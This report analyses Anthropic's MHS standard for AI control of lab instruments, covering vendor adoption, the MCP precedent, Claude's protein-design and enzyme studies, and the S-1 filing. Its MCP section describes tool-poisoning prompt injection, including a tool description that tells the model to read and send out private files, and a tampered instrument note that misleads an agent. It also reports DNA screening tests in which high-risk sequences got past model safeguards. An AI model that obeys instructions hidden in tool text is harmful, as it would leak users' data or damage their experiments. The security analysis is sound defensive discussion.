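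*SecureMaxx* is a prototype that a team built in under 48 hours. Its developers argue that companies making DNA to order should screen requests before filling them, and that AI companies should screen any prompt that involves genetic sequences. They consider models very poor at identifying sequences without a separate tool. In their tests, high-risk sequences placed in several research scenarios all got past the built-in protections. The developers were promoting their own tool, and they tested the handling of sequences, not access to automated equipment.

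AI companies also filter what their models read and write. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the report that accompanies the model, Anthropic describes cybersecurity filters that block some harmless requests to leave a wider safety margin. Anthropic had found no way around the safeguards that it rated critical. Those results concern hacking, so they can't show whether a filter would recognise a harmful experiment that an agent had split into hundreds of routine instrument commands.

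MHS would also let people work outside such filters, either with a model that has weaker safeguards or with a finished script. The driver can't detect misuse, because it receives the same command to move 100 microlitres whether the liquid is water or something dangerous. Suppliers of DNA and other materials can check what a customer orders, a rental laboratory can examine a complete experiment before running it, and a university can control who enters the building.

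It is hard to judge how much MHS adds to the danger. A capable programmer with access to a laboratory could already automate its instruments, so the standard would matter most to people who lack that skill, and they would still need the equipment and materials. During the preview, Anthropic can decide who gets the software. Anthropic will lose that control once the standard is open source, and its usage rules will apply only to people who use its models. Its guidance for safe deployment will then need to list the checks that have become the responsibility of laboratories and equipment makers.

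## Vendor commitments and the precedent of the Model Context Protocol

It is still uncertain how many equipment makers will accept that responsibility. At launch, Anthropic named ten suppliers of equipment and software that were building, testing or considering support for MHS. Two of them, Universal Robots and Doosan, make robot arms. The other eight made commitments of very different strength:

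| Company | Product | Commitment in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tecan | Fluent liquid handlers | Adding support |
| Automata | LINQ, software that runs automated laboratories | Adding support |
| MBF Bioscience | ScanImage microscope software | Building a driver |
| AWS | Strands Robots software | Adding support, with a private early version |
| Hugging Face | LeRobot robotics library | Adding support |
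| Raspberry Pi | Several products, after successful tests with a camera | Adding support |
| QIAGEN | QIAsymphony Connect, which purifies DNA and RNA | Running a proof of concept |
| Danaher | Its instruments and autonomous laboratories | Exploring |

None of the eight offered a finished MHS product for general sale. QIAGEN's project is less demanding than most. According to Anthropic, it explores how agents could help laboratories find instrument faults faster and guide operators through recovery. The operator making the repair can reject bad advice, so QIAGEN can learn from the project without letting an agent handle the samples.

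### Changes since the launch

Danaher, which made the weakest commitment, has since announced several other AI projects. Robinson (2026) reported in *Danaher to Launch AI-Powered Autonomous Research Lab* that the company plans its own laboratory. On 14 October Danaher (2026) announced a collaboration with Nvidia on autonomous science, and in November it announced a partnership with Microsoft. According to EconoTimes' *Danaher Partners With Microsoft on AI-Connected Laboratory Instruments* (2026), agents running on Microsoft's software will read experimental results and direct instruments. Danaher plans the first commercial application for 2026 and more instruments for 2027, but it gave no such dates for MHS at launch.

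Tecan was already working with Nvidia when MHS appeared. The two companies made their collaboration public in March 2026, and on 2 December Tecan announced that, as the next step, AI agents could plan, simulate and run protocols on its machines under the control of Nvidia's OpenShell. This software isolates an agent, manages its passwords, restricts its outgoing connections and logs every request for access. Tecan mentioned neither MHS nor Anthropic. An agent running inside OpenShell could still use MHS, so Tecan has not necessarily dropped its plan to support the standard, but it no longer needs MHS to let customers run its machines with AI agents.

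Anthropic has gained at least one instrument maker for its MHS research programme since August. Robinson (2026) reported in *Waters* in October that Waters, which makes instruments for separating and identifying chemicals, is joining. Waters AI Link, the company's own product for AI agents, uses MCP to connect them to its laboratory software. Agents can use it to create a method, run the instrument and process the results. Waters planned a general release for November. A manufacturer can therefore give agents access to its instruments through MCP alone, so MHS has to offer something more, such as shared descriptions and limits across different makers' devices.

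Hamilton, Agilent and Thermo Fisher Scientific were not on Anthropic's launch list. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, describes Hamilton as an established maker of laboratory automation with more than 3,000 employees. Anthropic presented its list as examples, so these companies may be testing MHS without saying so. Their absence matters most to laboratories that want official drivers, since outsiders can write unofficial ones. Thermo Fisher makes both the plate reader and the robotic arm that Carnegie Mellon connected. Its *Developing flexible future-proof laboratory instrumentation* recommends a reliable programming interface with a command for every function, but the Carnegie Mellon team had to operate the plate reader through its on-screen program.

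### A missing rack and a microscope

Automata (2026) demonstrated MHS the day after the launch. A robotic arm went to fetch a rack of tubes, but the rack was missing. Most scheduling programs would stop and wait for a person. LINQ instead called Claude, which used cameras on the bench to confirm this. The system located the rack in a centrifuge, and Claude proposed that the arm pick it up, put it on the scanner and repeat the scan. LINQ assessed the proposal, replanned the run and carried it out, checking the camera again before continuing.

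In this arrangement Claude diagnoses the problem and proposes a remedy, and LINQ accepts or rejects it. A scheduler that already tracks every device is well placed to reject a proposal that would cause a collision. The demonstration shows that the two can work together on at least one fault. Automata has not published how many attempts it made, how often Claude misdiagnosed the fault or how often LINQ rejected its proposals.

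According to Automata, misplaced plates, racks and other items cause about 80% of the errors associated with its robotic arm. If Claude could resolve nine in ten of those, the number of arm errors that need a person would fall by 72%. Total stoppages would fall by less, because liquid handlers and incubators fail too. Even if the arm returns a misplaced rack to the right place, the experiment may be worthless if the samples sat in a warm centrifuge for three hours. The recovery software would therefore have to check how long the samples were there as well as where they were.

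MBF Bioscience's project could reach more laboratories at once, since hundreds of neuroscience laboratories use ScanImage. The program already controls lasers, stages and other microscope parts from many manufacturers. MBF Bioscience says the remaining difficulty is often connecting the microscope to the rest of an experiment, such as the devices that show an animal a stimulus, reward it and film its behaviour. Scientists usually write custom scripts for this. An MHS client could instead control the microscope through the same interface as the other devices, and distinguish a failing run from a slow one.

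So far this is a plan with a driver in testing, and MBF Bioscience has reported no experiments with it. Its value also depends on other companies, because the scientist still has to write scripts for the reward dispenser and the video system if they have no MHS drivers.

### Why each adopter helps the next

Economists call this a network effect: a standard becomes more useful to each user as more products support it. Suppose that a share p of all device models have an MHS driver, and a laboratory needs k different devices for an experiment. If support is spread at random, the chance that all k have a driver is

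pᵏ

If a set-up has six devices and half of all models are supported, the chance that all six are supported is 1.6%. That chance rises to 4.7% when 60% of models are supported, and to 53% at 90%. Early adopters therefore add far fewer complete set-ups than the last few do, which is one reason promising standards stall.

AI agents weaken the effect because they can write the missing drivers. The laboratory would have to write k(1 − p) drivers on average, which is three when half of all models are supported. Support from each additional manufacturer saves the laboratory about as much work as the last, so the standard is useful even when only half of all models are supported. This makes MHS less dependent on rapid adoption than SiLA was, although an official driver is still likely to be more reliable than one an agent wrote quickly.

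The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1985 that companies can stay with an old standard even when all of them would gain from switching, if each is unsure whether the others will follow. Announcing ten suppliers together may reduce that uncertainty. It works less well when some suppliers are listed as "exploring" and others as "building", because a manufacturer can see that some of the others are also waiting.

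A manufacturer might support MHS to win customers who want agents to run their equipment, or to avoid being the only one whose machines are incompatible. Forlini quotes Alek Kemeny of Anthropic on the goal, which is that scientists can buy a device and "out of the box it works". Small manufacturers could benefit most because few integrators will write a driver for a rare instrument. Supporting MHS also lets a manufacturer hedge. Tecan, for example, can work with both Nvidia and Anthropic and will lose little if one project fails.

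Companies that earn money from integration have more to lose. Beckman Coulter's *Device List and Integrations* advertises that its staff have connected more than 300 devices from over 60 other manufacturers, including a plate reader from its competitor Tecan. This business may make Beckman Coulter's parent company, Danaher, more cautious about a standard that lets customers do the integration themselves. Biosero's *Green Button Go Drivers* describes a library covering more than 350 devices, which the company promises to maintain. The library would be worth less if every new instrument came with an MHS driver. Both companies could still sell maintenance, scheduling and testing, and MHS would spare them from writing some drivers.

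Liability is another reason for manufacturers to hold back. If an agent crashes a robot arm into a centrifuge, the owner may ask the manufacturer to repair it under warranty. The manufacturer would need a record of what the agent did and a policy on whose mistakes the warranty covers. It might let agents read measurements long before it lets them move anything.

### What "model-agnostic" leaves open

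Anthropic promises that MHS works with any company's models, but that doesn't settle who controls the standard. A laboratory could replace Claude with an OpenAI model and keep its drivers, but Anthropic would still decide what the next version of a driver must contain. Anthropic also currently decides who gets into the preview.

An open licence would limit this power, because others could develop their own version of the standard if Anthropic made a change they disliked. But a rival version would divide the manufacturers, and the laboratory with six devices would again have a low value of p. In practice, whoever maintains the main version keeps considerable influence. Neutral governance would require a process in which manufacturers, laboratories and competing AI companies could propose changes and no single company could decide the outcome.

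Equal access to the interface also doesn't guarantee equal performance. If developers test their plain-language descriptions only with Claude, they will fix the sentences it misinterprets and leave those that other models misinterpret, even if they don't intend to favor Claude.

### How MCP spread

Rivals have already adopted one Anthropic standard, MCP. Anthropic released it on 25 November 2024, and OpenAI began to support it in March 2025. Google announced support in its Gemini models in April, and Microsoft announced support in Windows in May. In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that Anthropic founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

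At the time of the transfer, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers, which are programs that give models access to a tool or data source. It also reported over 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with MCP. That figure far exceeds the number of developers, because automated systems download the same kit each time they rebuild a program. Still, MCP has clearly spread well beyond Anthropic, including into laboratory software. Waters AI Link is one example, and SelectScience's *Lab Thread links AI to lab data* describes another, an MCP server that gives AI assistants access to a laboratory's data.

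OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all adopted MCP while Anthropic still controlled it, so independent governance was not a condition for adoption. However, Anthropic had published the specification and code at launch under an open licence, along with ready-made connectors for services such as GitHub and Slack. Anyone who disliked Anthropic's decisions could have made a separate version. MHS had none of this three months after its launch. The transfer of MCP gave the foundation's board oversight of money and membership, but MCP's existing maintainers, some of them from Anthropic, kept control of its technical direction.

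MCP spread faster than its security improved. The first version had no standard way to check whether a user was allowed to reach a remote server, and the maintainers added one in March 2025. In April the security company Invariant Labs described "tool poisoning", in which an attacker hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. In its example, the description of a tool for adding two numbers also contained instructions to read the user's private files and send them out. In July the security company JFrog disclosed a flaw in mcp-remote, a program for connecting to remote servers, that let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer. JFrog rated the flaw's severity 9.6 out of 10, and people had downloaded the program more than 437,000 times.

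Tool poisoning is also a concern for MHS, because MHS reference files contain plain language that a model reads and tends to trust. If someone changed the heater's note in the earlier example to "remove the lid before heating", the driver would still enforce the 80 °C maximum, but an agent that followed the note would dry out every plate. A digital signature could reveal that someone had altered the file after its owner approved it, but it could not protect a laboratory that downloaded a driver from a dishonest author.

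### Where the comparison fails

An AI company could adopt MCP by changing its own software, and a developer can often write a connector in a day and replace it the following week. Rival AI companies can adopt MHS almost as easily, since any agent that supports MCP should be able to reach an MHS device. Their support would be weak evidence that the standard will succeed. Its success depends mainly on instrument makers and laboratories, whose costs are higher and whose products change slowly.

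Tecan published the first edition of its *Fluent Operating Manual* (2025) in August 2017 and was still revising it eight years later. If laboratories keep instruments for 12 years and replace them at an even rate, a standard that comes only with new machines will reach a quarter of instruments after three years and half after six. Manufacturers could speed this up with software updates that add a driver to the ordinary computers controlling many of these machines, but only for models they still support.

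Validation slows adoption further in regulated laboratories. Tecan sells separate software, Fluent Gx Assurance, to help customers in clinical laboratories, drug manufacturing and quality control comply with regulations. Waters similarly offers AI Link on waters_connect but points customers to its Empower software for regulated work. MHS will probably spread first in research, where a scientist can try a new driver without revalidating a production process, but success there would not show that a drug manufacturer could use it.

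Mistakes can also do more damage in hardware. MCP's maintainers could release an imperfect version and fix it while people used it. An instrument maker that does the same may have to replace broken parts, and its customers may lose samples they cannot collect again. Anthropic therefore has good reason to test MHS more thoroughly before publishing it, even though publishing early helped MCP.

### Signs of adoption

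A shipped driver would be better evidence than another announcement, particularly if the manufacturer promises to maintain it for the life of the instrument. The evidence would be stronger still if a laboratory with no ties to Anthropic downloaded the driver, ran it unchanged and was still using it a year later. Counts of downloads or participating companies would be weaker evidence, because download figures can be inflated, as MCP's was, and the companies counted may only be "exploring", as in Danaher's case.

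A public conformance test would be another sign. It could check that every driver rejects values above its limit and reports an error, and that a device enters its manufacturer's declared safe state if the agent disconnects during a task. Manufacturers would have to publish failures as well as passes, and someone other than Anthropic or the manufacturer should run the tests.

Testing MHS with other companies' models would be easy and would directly address the claim that it is open. A laboratory could keep its instruments, drivers and reference files the same, give the same jobs to Claude and to models from OpenAI and Google, and count completed runs, rejected commands and requests for help. Some difference would be normal because the models differ in ability. If the other models did much worse than Claude with MHS but not with the manufacturers' own interfaces, the MHS descriptions would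 probably be suited to Claude better than to the others.

Laboratories could test whether the standard saves time by using a method that Dave Leitham of Waters recommends for AI Link. Robinson quotes him advising each laboratory to use its own earlier performance as the baseline, including the time from sample to reviewed result, the number of manual steps, repeat analyses and the cost per result. Leitham expects development work to shrink from weeks to days but declines to promise one figure for everyone. By recording the same measures before and after adopting MHS, laboratories could also see whether a quick set-up leads to cheaper or more reliable experiments.

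## What company records show about Anthropic's aims

Anthropic announced MHS without a price and promised to release it as open source, so any benefit to the company will have to be indirect. MHS could plausibly be a public-benefit project, a way to sell more use of Claude, an attempt to shape a standard that others will depend on, or a way to appeal to investors before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Company records show which plans came first and where the company put its effort, but they can't establish what its leaders privately wanted.

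### Two years of plans for science

In October 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, and expected it would be able to control laboratory equipment through a computer. He also warned that cells and animals grow at their own speed, which limits how fast experiments can go.

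A year later, on 20 October 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Life Sciences, which Cone (2025), in *Anthropic launches Claude Life Sciences for research using AI*, described as the company's first formal entry into life sciences research. The service connected Claude to tools that biologists already used, such as Benchling, an electronic notebook, and PubMed, a database of medical articles. In its launch post, Anthropic called faster scientific progress "a core part" of its public benefit mission and said it eventually wanted AI models to make discoveries autonomously. It also advertised help with regulatory submissions and noted that drug companies used Claude in sales. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life sciences research, called the field "a big investment area".

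Two weeks later Kauderer-Abrams told Tech Brew (2025) that once Claude was superhuman at the tasks around an experiment, it would be time to "close the loop" and have Claude help run the experiment itself. MHS, launched almost ten months after that interview, serves this aim.

In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced partnerships with the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, and with HHMI, whose Janelia campus helped develop MHS. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), published on 30 June, introduced an app that brings together the software researchers use most and keeps a record of the work that others can check.

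At the launch event, Anthropic also announced its own drug discovery programme for neglected diseases, which drug companies tend to avoid because the patients can't pay much. R&D World reported that Anthropic presented the programme as a way to gain experience and credibility with the drug companies it wants as customers. Kauderer-Abrams did not explain what Anthropic would do with a promising drug candidate. The programme's value to patients depends heavily on what happens at that stage, because clinical trials are the expensive part of developing a drug.

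Anthropic's AI for Science programme gives some scientists free credits for using Claude through its API. Noqta reported that researchers could apply for up to $30,000 until 15 July 2026. The credits help laboratories that could not otherwise afford the models, and they get scientists used to working with Claude. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its work with these laboratories also helps it find new applications.

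Better training data may be another motive. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs* quotes Kauderer-Abrams as saying that biology is harder to teach a model than mathematics or programming because there is often "no single unambiguous source of truth" to train on. Experiments can supply some of the missing answers, so an AI company has a reason to want laboratory results even if it never sells a drug. The MHS announcement does not mention training Claude on data from partners' instruments, so this motive fits Anthropic's own laboratory better than it fits the standard.

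### The protein study

Nine days before it launched MHS, Anthropic published its most thoroughly measured result in biology. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes how two Claude models designed minibinders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target protein. Many drugs work by attaching to a target this way.

Claude chose where on each target the proteins should attach, ran specialised protein-design programs, and selected 30 designs per target. Anthropic's staff wrote a long initial prompt, approved requests for network access and kept the computers running, but gave no scientific advice once the work began. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made the proteins and measured whether they attached to their targets.

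The laboratories tested 1,320 designs against 15 targets and found 354 binders, with at least one for 14 of the targets. Anthropic published the hit rates for three main set-ups. The other numbers in this table follow from those rates and the 30 designs per target:

| Set-up | Targets | Designs | Binders | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all targets in one session | 13 | 390 | 88 | 22.6% |
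| Mythos Preview, all targets in one session | 13 | 390 | 104 | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, one target per session | 15 | 450 | 158 | 35.1% |

These rows total 1,230 designs and 350 binders. The missing 90 designs and 4 binders probably come from extra sessions in which Opus 4.8 worked on single targets that had proved difficult. If so, its hit rate in those sessions was only about 4%, and Anthropic's headline range of 22% to 35% excludes them.

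Anthropic attributes the rise from 26.7% to 35.1% to letting Mythos Preview concentrate on one target at a time. But the separate sessions also allowed more computing time, up to 2,500 hours per target on Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with about 900 in the shared session (up to 12,500 in total). The two sets of targets also differed slightly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of concentration.

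For comparison, Anthropic gives a typical hit rate of 10–15%, calculated from a public database of designs by other teams, who worked on a different mix of targets. The comparison on RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, is fairer because Adaptyv Bio had held a design competition for the same target. Mythos Preview's hit rate was 40% (12 of 30 designs), compared with 3.7% for the competitors. With only 30 designs, the 95% Wilson interval is about 25% to 58%, but its lower end is still far above the competitors' rate.

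A hit can still be a weak binder. Scientists measure the strength of binding by the dissociation constant K_D. If there is much more binder than target, the share of target molecules with a binder attached is

c/(c + K_D)

where c is the concentration of the binder. At 10 nanomolar, a binder with a K_D of 1 nanomolar occupies 91% of the target, while one with a K_D of 1,000 occupies 1%. Both count as hits. Claude produced strong binders, with a K_D below 10 nanomolar, for at least six targets. For BBF-14, an artificial protein that serves as a difficult test, it found only three weak ones. All 90 designs for maltose-binding protein failed.

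The study is good evidence that Claude can do a specialist's computer work in protein design, but it did not test whether Claude can operate equipment. Claude's part ended with a list of designs. Anthropic's staff ordered the physical tests, and the two outside companies carried them out. Adaptyv Bio describes the next step as a loop in which an AI system sends designs to an automated laboratory and learns from the measurements. MHS could provide part of that connection, but this campaign included only one round of design and testing.

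The same post reports a smaller test in chemistry. Claude Opus 5 calculated the purity of one sample from the raw instrument files and got 96.4%, while the laboratory that made the measurements got 96.33%. One file was in an undocumented format, so Claude worked out the encoding and checked it against the instrument's own totals for 2,664 scans. This is useful for laboratories with closed instruments, but it only lets an agent read the results, not control the machine.

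Anthropic contrasts Claude's report, which was ready within 25 minutes, with the laboratory's, which arrived after four days. Most of those four days were probably spent waiting. For one of the two types of measurement, the laboratory's records show about two minutes of hands-on work to process each measurement.

Anthropic restricts access to some of this ability. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reported that Claude Fable 5, then the company's most capable model, blocked protein design and other sensitive biology, and that Anthropic was preparing access for vetted scientists. At least for a while, the company was giving up some sales to reduce the risk of misuse.

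### A biology laboratory and a disputed enzyme

When Anthropic launched MHS, it was already running an undisclosed biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. *TechCrunch* revealed the laboratory on 18 September 2026, and Anthropic announced the laboratory's first result five days later. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), the company said it had operated the laboratory since spring, handled no pathogens that infect humans, and left all the laboratory work to human scientists. Leaving that work to humans may be a safety measure, but it also means that almost a month after the MHS launch, Anthropic was not presenting its own laboratory as one that Claude could run.

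*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) explains that Anthropic wanted to test whether general AI models could speed up the search for useful molecules in nature. The company's scientists chose reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and have many uses in biotechnology. About 950 Claude agents then searched for unusual examples.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the agents surveyed 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. The agents then identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026).

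One candidate came from jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene sits next to a partner gene and a row of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. Anthropic named the family array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system in which repeated DNA separates stored fragments of viruses. Yoon and colleagues found that the ART repeats are highly active when one of these phages infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, and that they appear as separate units. This suggests that the enzyme works with a set of different RNAs.

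Nobody yet knows what the system does, so how much Claude has discovered is debatable. Anthropic calls the finding a "novel enzyme system", but Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, describes it more modestly as an unusual pattern of DNA.

The history of CRISPR gives some support to both descriptions. Researchers in Japan noticed its repeats in 1987, but no experiment showed that they help bacteria resist viruses until 2007, and scientists didn't turn the system into a tool for cutting chosen DNA until 2012. The first observation was valuable, but it didn't reveal the repeats' function or their use, and most odd patterns never lead to a gene editor. Claude and Anthropic's scientists have found a family of genes with an unusual structure and shown that it is active. The term "CRISPR-like" describes the family's layout, not a known function.

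The dispute over credit began within days. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that a University of Copenhagen scientist said Anthropic's finding matched work by the scientist's team, which had been sharing its research with Claude. The scientist said the team had studied these enzymes for four years. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) adds that the earlier description was in unpublished doctoral work.

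The Copenhagen team may have found the system first, and dated notes or a thesis draft could establish that even if Anthropic's agents later found it independently. A separate, more serious possibility is that the agents got the idea from Copenhagen. What someone tells Claude does not automatically become available in other people's sessions, but it could reach a later model if Anthropic trained that model on the conversations.

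Anthropic bases its case for an independent discovery on the agents' session transcripts. According to Yoon and colleagues, these show that Claude examined the DNA directly and recognised the repeats as unusual. The team also linked this behaviour to signals inside the Mythos 5 model that respond to repeated DNA. This is fairly good evidence of how Claude spotted the pattern during the search, but it can't rule out that something from training made the model more likely to pick this family from thousands of candidates.

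Anthropic could address that directly by searching the training data for the Copenhagen conversations. It could also repeat the survey with a model whose training ended before those conversations. If that model chose ART about as often, the Copenhagen work probably made little difference.

### The prospectus and the money

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies must provide before they sell shares to the public. On its cover, the company describes itself as a public benefit corporation, a type of business that must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

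A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can elect most of its board. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. These arrangements let Anthropic keep paying for slow scientific projects when outside shareholders object, but they don't require it to support any particular project.

*Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, summarises Anthropic's accounts. Revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The company made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, between April and June. About 83% of the 2025 revenue came from customers paying according to how much they used the models. By Huxiu's count, Anthropic has committed to spend more than $530 billion on computing over the next eight to ten years, so it needs usage to keep growing.

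Anthropic priced the shares at $83 each on 18 November, and trading began the next day. When the offering closed on 20 November, Anthropic and some existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares. The company sold about 1.103 billion of them, raising roughly $91.6 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026).

Science features prominently in the filing. Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, quotes a passage in which Anthropic tells investors that it has begun to make biological discoveries with Claude. Its example is "a molecular machine" that might become a biotechnology tool, "perhaps for gene editing". This is almost certainly the ART system. The passage appeared a month after the Copenhagen scientist challenged the finding, but the text Turner quotes doesn't mention the challenge or that the system's function is unknown. "Might" and "perhaps" keep the passage accurate,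 but an investor could easily think the work was further along than it was.

Anthropic also writes that AI could cure cancer, Alzheimer's disease and heart disease. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* presents this ambition as the company's plan for sustaining growth after the offering, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, identifies the core business plan as using AI to improve AI. The two readings can be compatible, since Anthropic could also sell a better model to drug companies, but Mowshowitz's reading makes biology one application among many.

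Anthropic's S-1 lists some risks that few companies would. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Huxiu counts nine risk factors about safety, six of them about AI itself, including weapons development and autonomous behaviour. Anthropic also concedes, in a passage Turner quotes, that guarding against AI's harms partly conflicts with the usual motives of a business that has to make money.

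Turner's selection of passages, Huxiu's list of main points and Mowshowitz's ten main conclusions don't mention MHS, robotics or manufacturing. This suggests that MHS, if it appears in the 338-page filing, isn't a central part of the case for buying the shares, though three selections aren't enough to show that the filing omits any of these subjects.

### Public benefit, revenue and control of the standard

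Years of records support the public-benefit explanation. Amodei wrote about how AI could speed up biology two years before the offering, and Anthropic has since given scientists free credits, started work on neglected diseases and promised to open MHS to rival models. However, most of these projects also help the business. The neglected-disease programme is meant to impress drug companies, and free credits can turn scientists into paying customers.

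Comparable work on biological databases shows how much rivals can gain from shared infrastructure. In a post on Anthropic's website, the researcher Laura Luebbert describes asking AI agents to retrieve virus sequences from a large public database whose search page was designed for people. Across 120 queries, the average accuracy of different systems ranged from 16.9% to 91.3%. Luebbert's team then gave the agents gget virus, a conventional program that retrieves the sequences in a fixed way. Every agent then scored above 90%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 99.7%.

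If MHS has a similar effect, laboratories' choice of model will matter less. That would be good for science, but it would make it harder for a company to lock customers in. It could still suit Anthropic if it expects to win customers on the quality of its models once the equipment is no longer an obstacle. Luebbert also expects that agents may soon not need such tools, although a fixed program would remain cheaper and easier to check.

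The revenue explanation fits the way Anthropic charges, since most of its revenue depends on usage. An agent that monitors experiments all night uses the model far more than a scientist who asks a few questions. But one of the best features of MHS reduces usage, because once Claude has written a script like QuEra's, the laser can recover thousands of times without another call to the model.

Any income from MHS would also have to be large to matter to Anthropic. Mowshowitz puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. If each laboratory spent a hypothetical $50,000 a year on Claude to run its instruments, Anthropic would need more than 13,000 laboratories to add 1% to its revenue. MHS therefore makes more sense as support for Anthropic's wider science business, including Claude Science and sales to drug companies, than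 as a major source of income.

There is less direct evidence that Anthropic wants control over a standard others depend on. It currently controls the specification and the preview, but it would also do so in the early stages of a sincere public project. Anthropic gave MCP to a foundation after rivals had adopted it, which makes it less likely that the company will try to keep MHS to itself permanently. Even without formal control, Anthropic would benefit from having designed the standard, because its engineers would know it best and its models would have the most practice with it.

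These three explanations are compatible, since the same software can speed up research, earn Anthropic money from extra use of Claude and give it influence over how agents control machines. Evidence favoring one explanation over the others would have to come from decisions where the aims conflict, such as whether to accept a change that helps OpenAI's models more than Claude, or whether to keep maintaining drivers for laboratories that mostly run scripts and pay very little.

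### Was MHS a story for investors?

The timing is consistent with this explanation, because Anthropic was already preparing for a possible share sale when it announced MHS. It had submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement on 1 June 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Science and MHS | Share offering |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Biology laboratory starts; QuEra tests MHS | |
| 1 June | | Confidential draft submitted |
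| 30 June | Claude Science launched | |
| 18 August | Protein study published | |
| 27 August | MHS preview opened | |
| 23 September | Enzyme system announced | |
| 26 October | | Registration statement made public |
| 19 November | | Trading begins |

Anthropic made at least four major science announcements between the draft and the public filing, so one was bound to fall shortly before the offering. The timing of MHS alone is therefore weak evidence of the company's aims. The work also can't have started as a late addition for investors, because Kauderer-Abrams had described the goal in November 2025 and QuEra was using MHS to run lasers in the spring.

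The offering could still have influenced when Anthropic announced MHS and how boldly the company described it. A company about to sell shares has an obvious reason to show that its technology can reach new markets, and "hours or minutes" is a more attractive promise than a range of times from five selected laboratories. But if MHS was mainly for investors, Anthropic would probably have featured it heavily in its case to them. Accounts of the filing suggest that the company emphasized biology instead, and the ART system is a much clearer example of a scientific result that Anthropic used to sell shares.

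### Manufacturing

Nearly all of this evidence concerns science. Anthropic set a public goal for science in 2025, and it has products for researchers, its own laboratory and a study that tested 1,320 designs. The evidence on manufacturing is mostly the MHS launch itself and the two robot makers involved in it. Anthropic's website also has an article about a technology services company, headed "UST is bringing Claude to physical AI", which suggests some commercial interest beyond laboratories.

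Forlini opened the Fortune article on MHS by asking readers to imagine a factory full of AI-powered equipment. But the six early projects that Anthropic described in detail at the launch came from five biology groups and a quantum computer maker, and none was on a production line. Anthropic has so far published too little about factories to tell whether they are a serious long-term aim or just another place where a general standard for devices could be useful.
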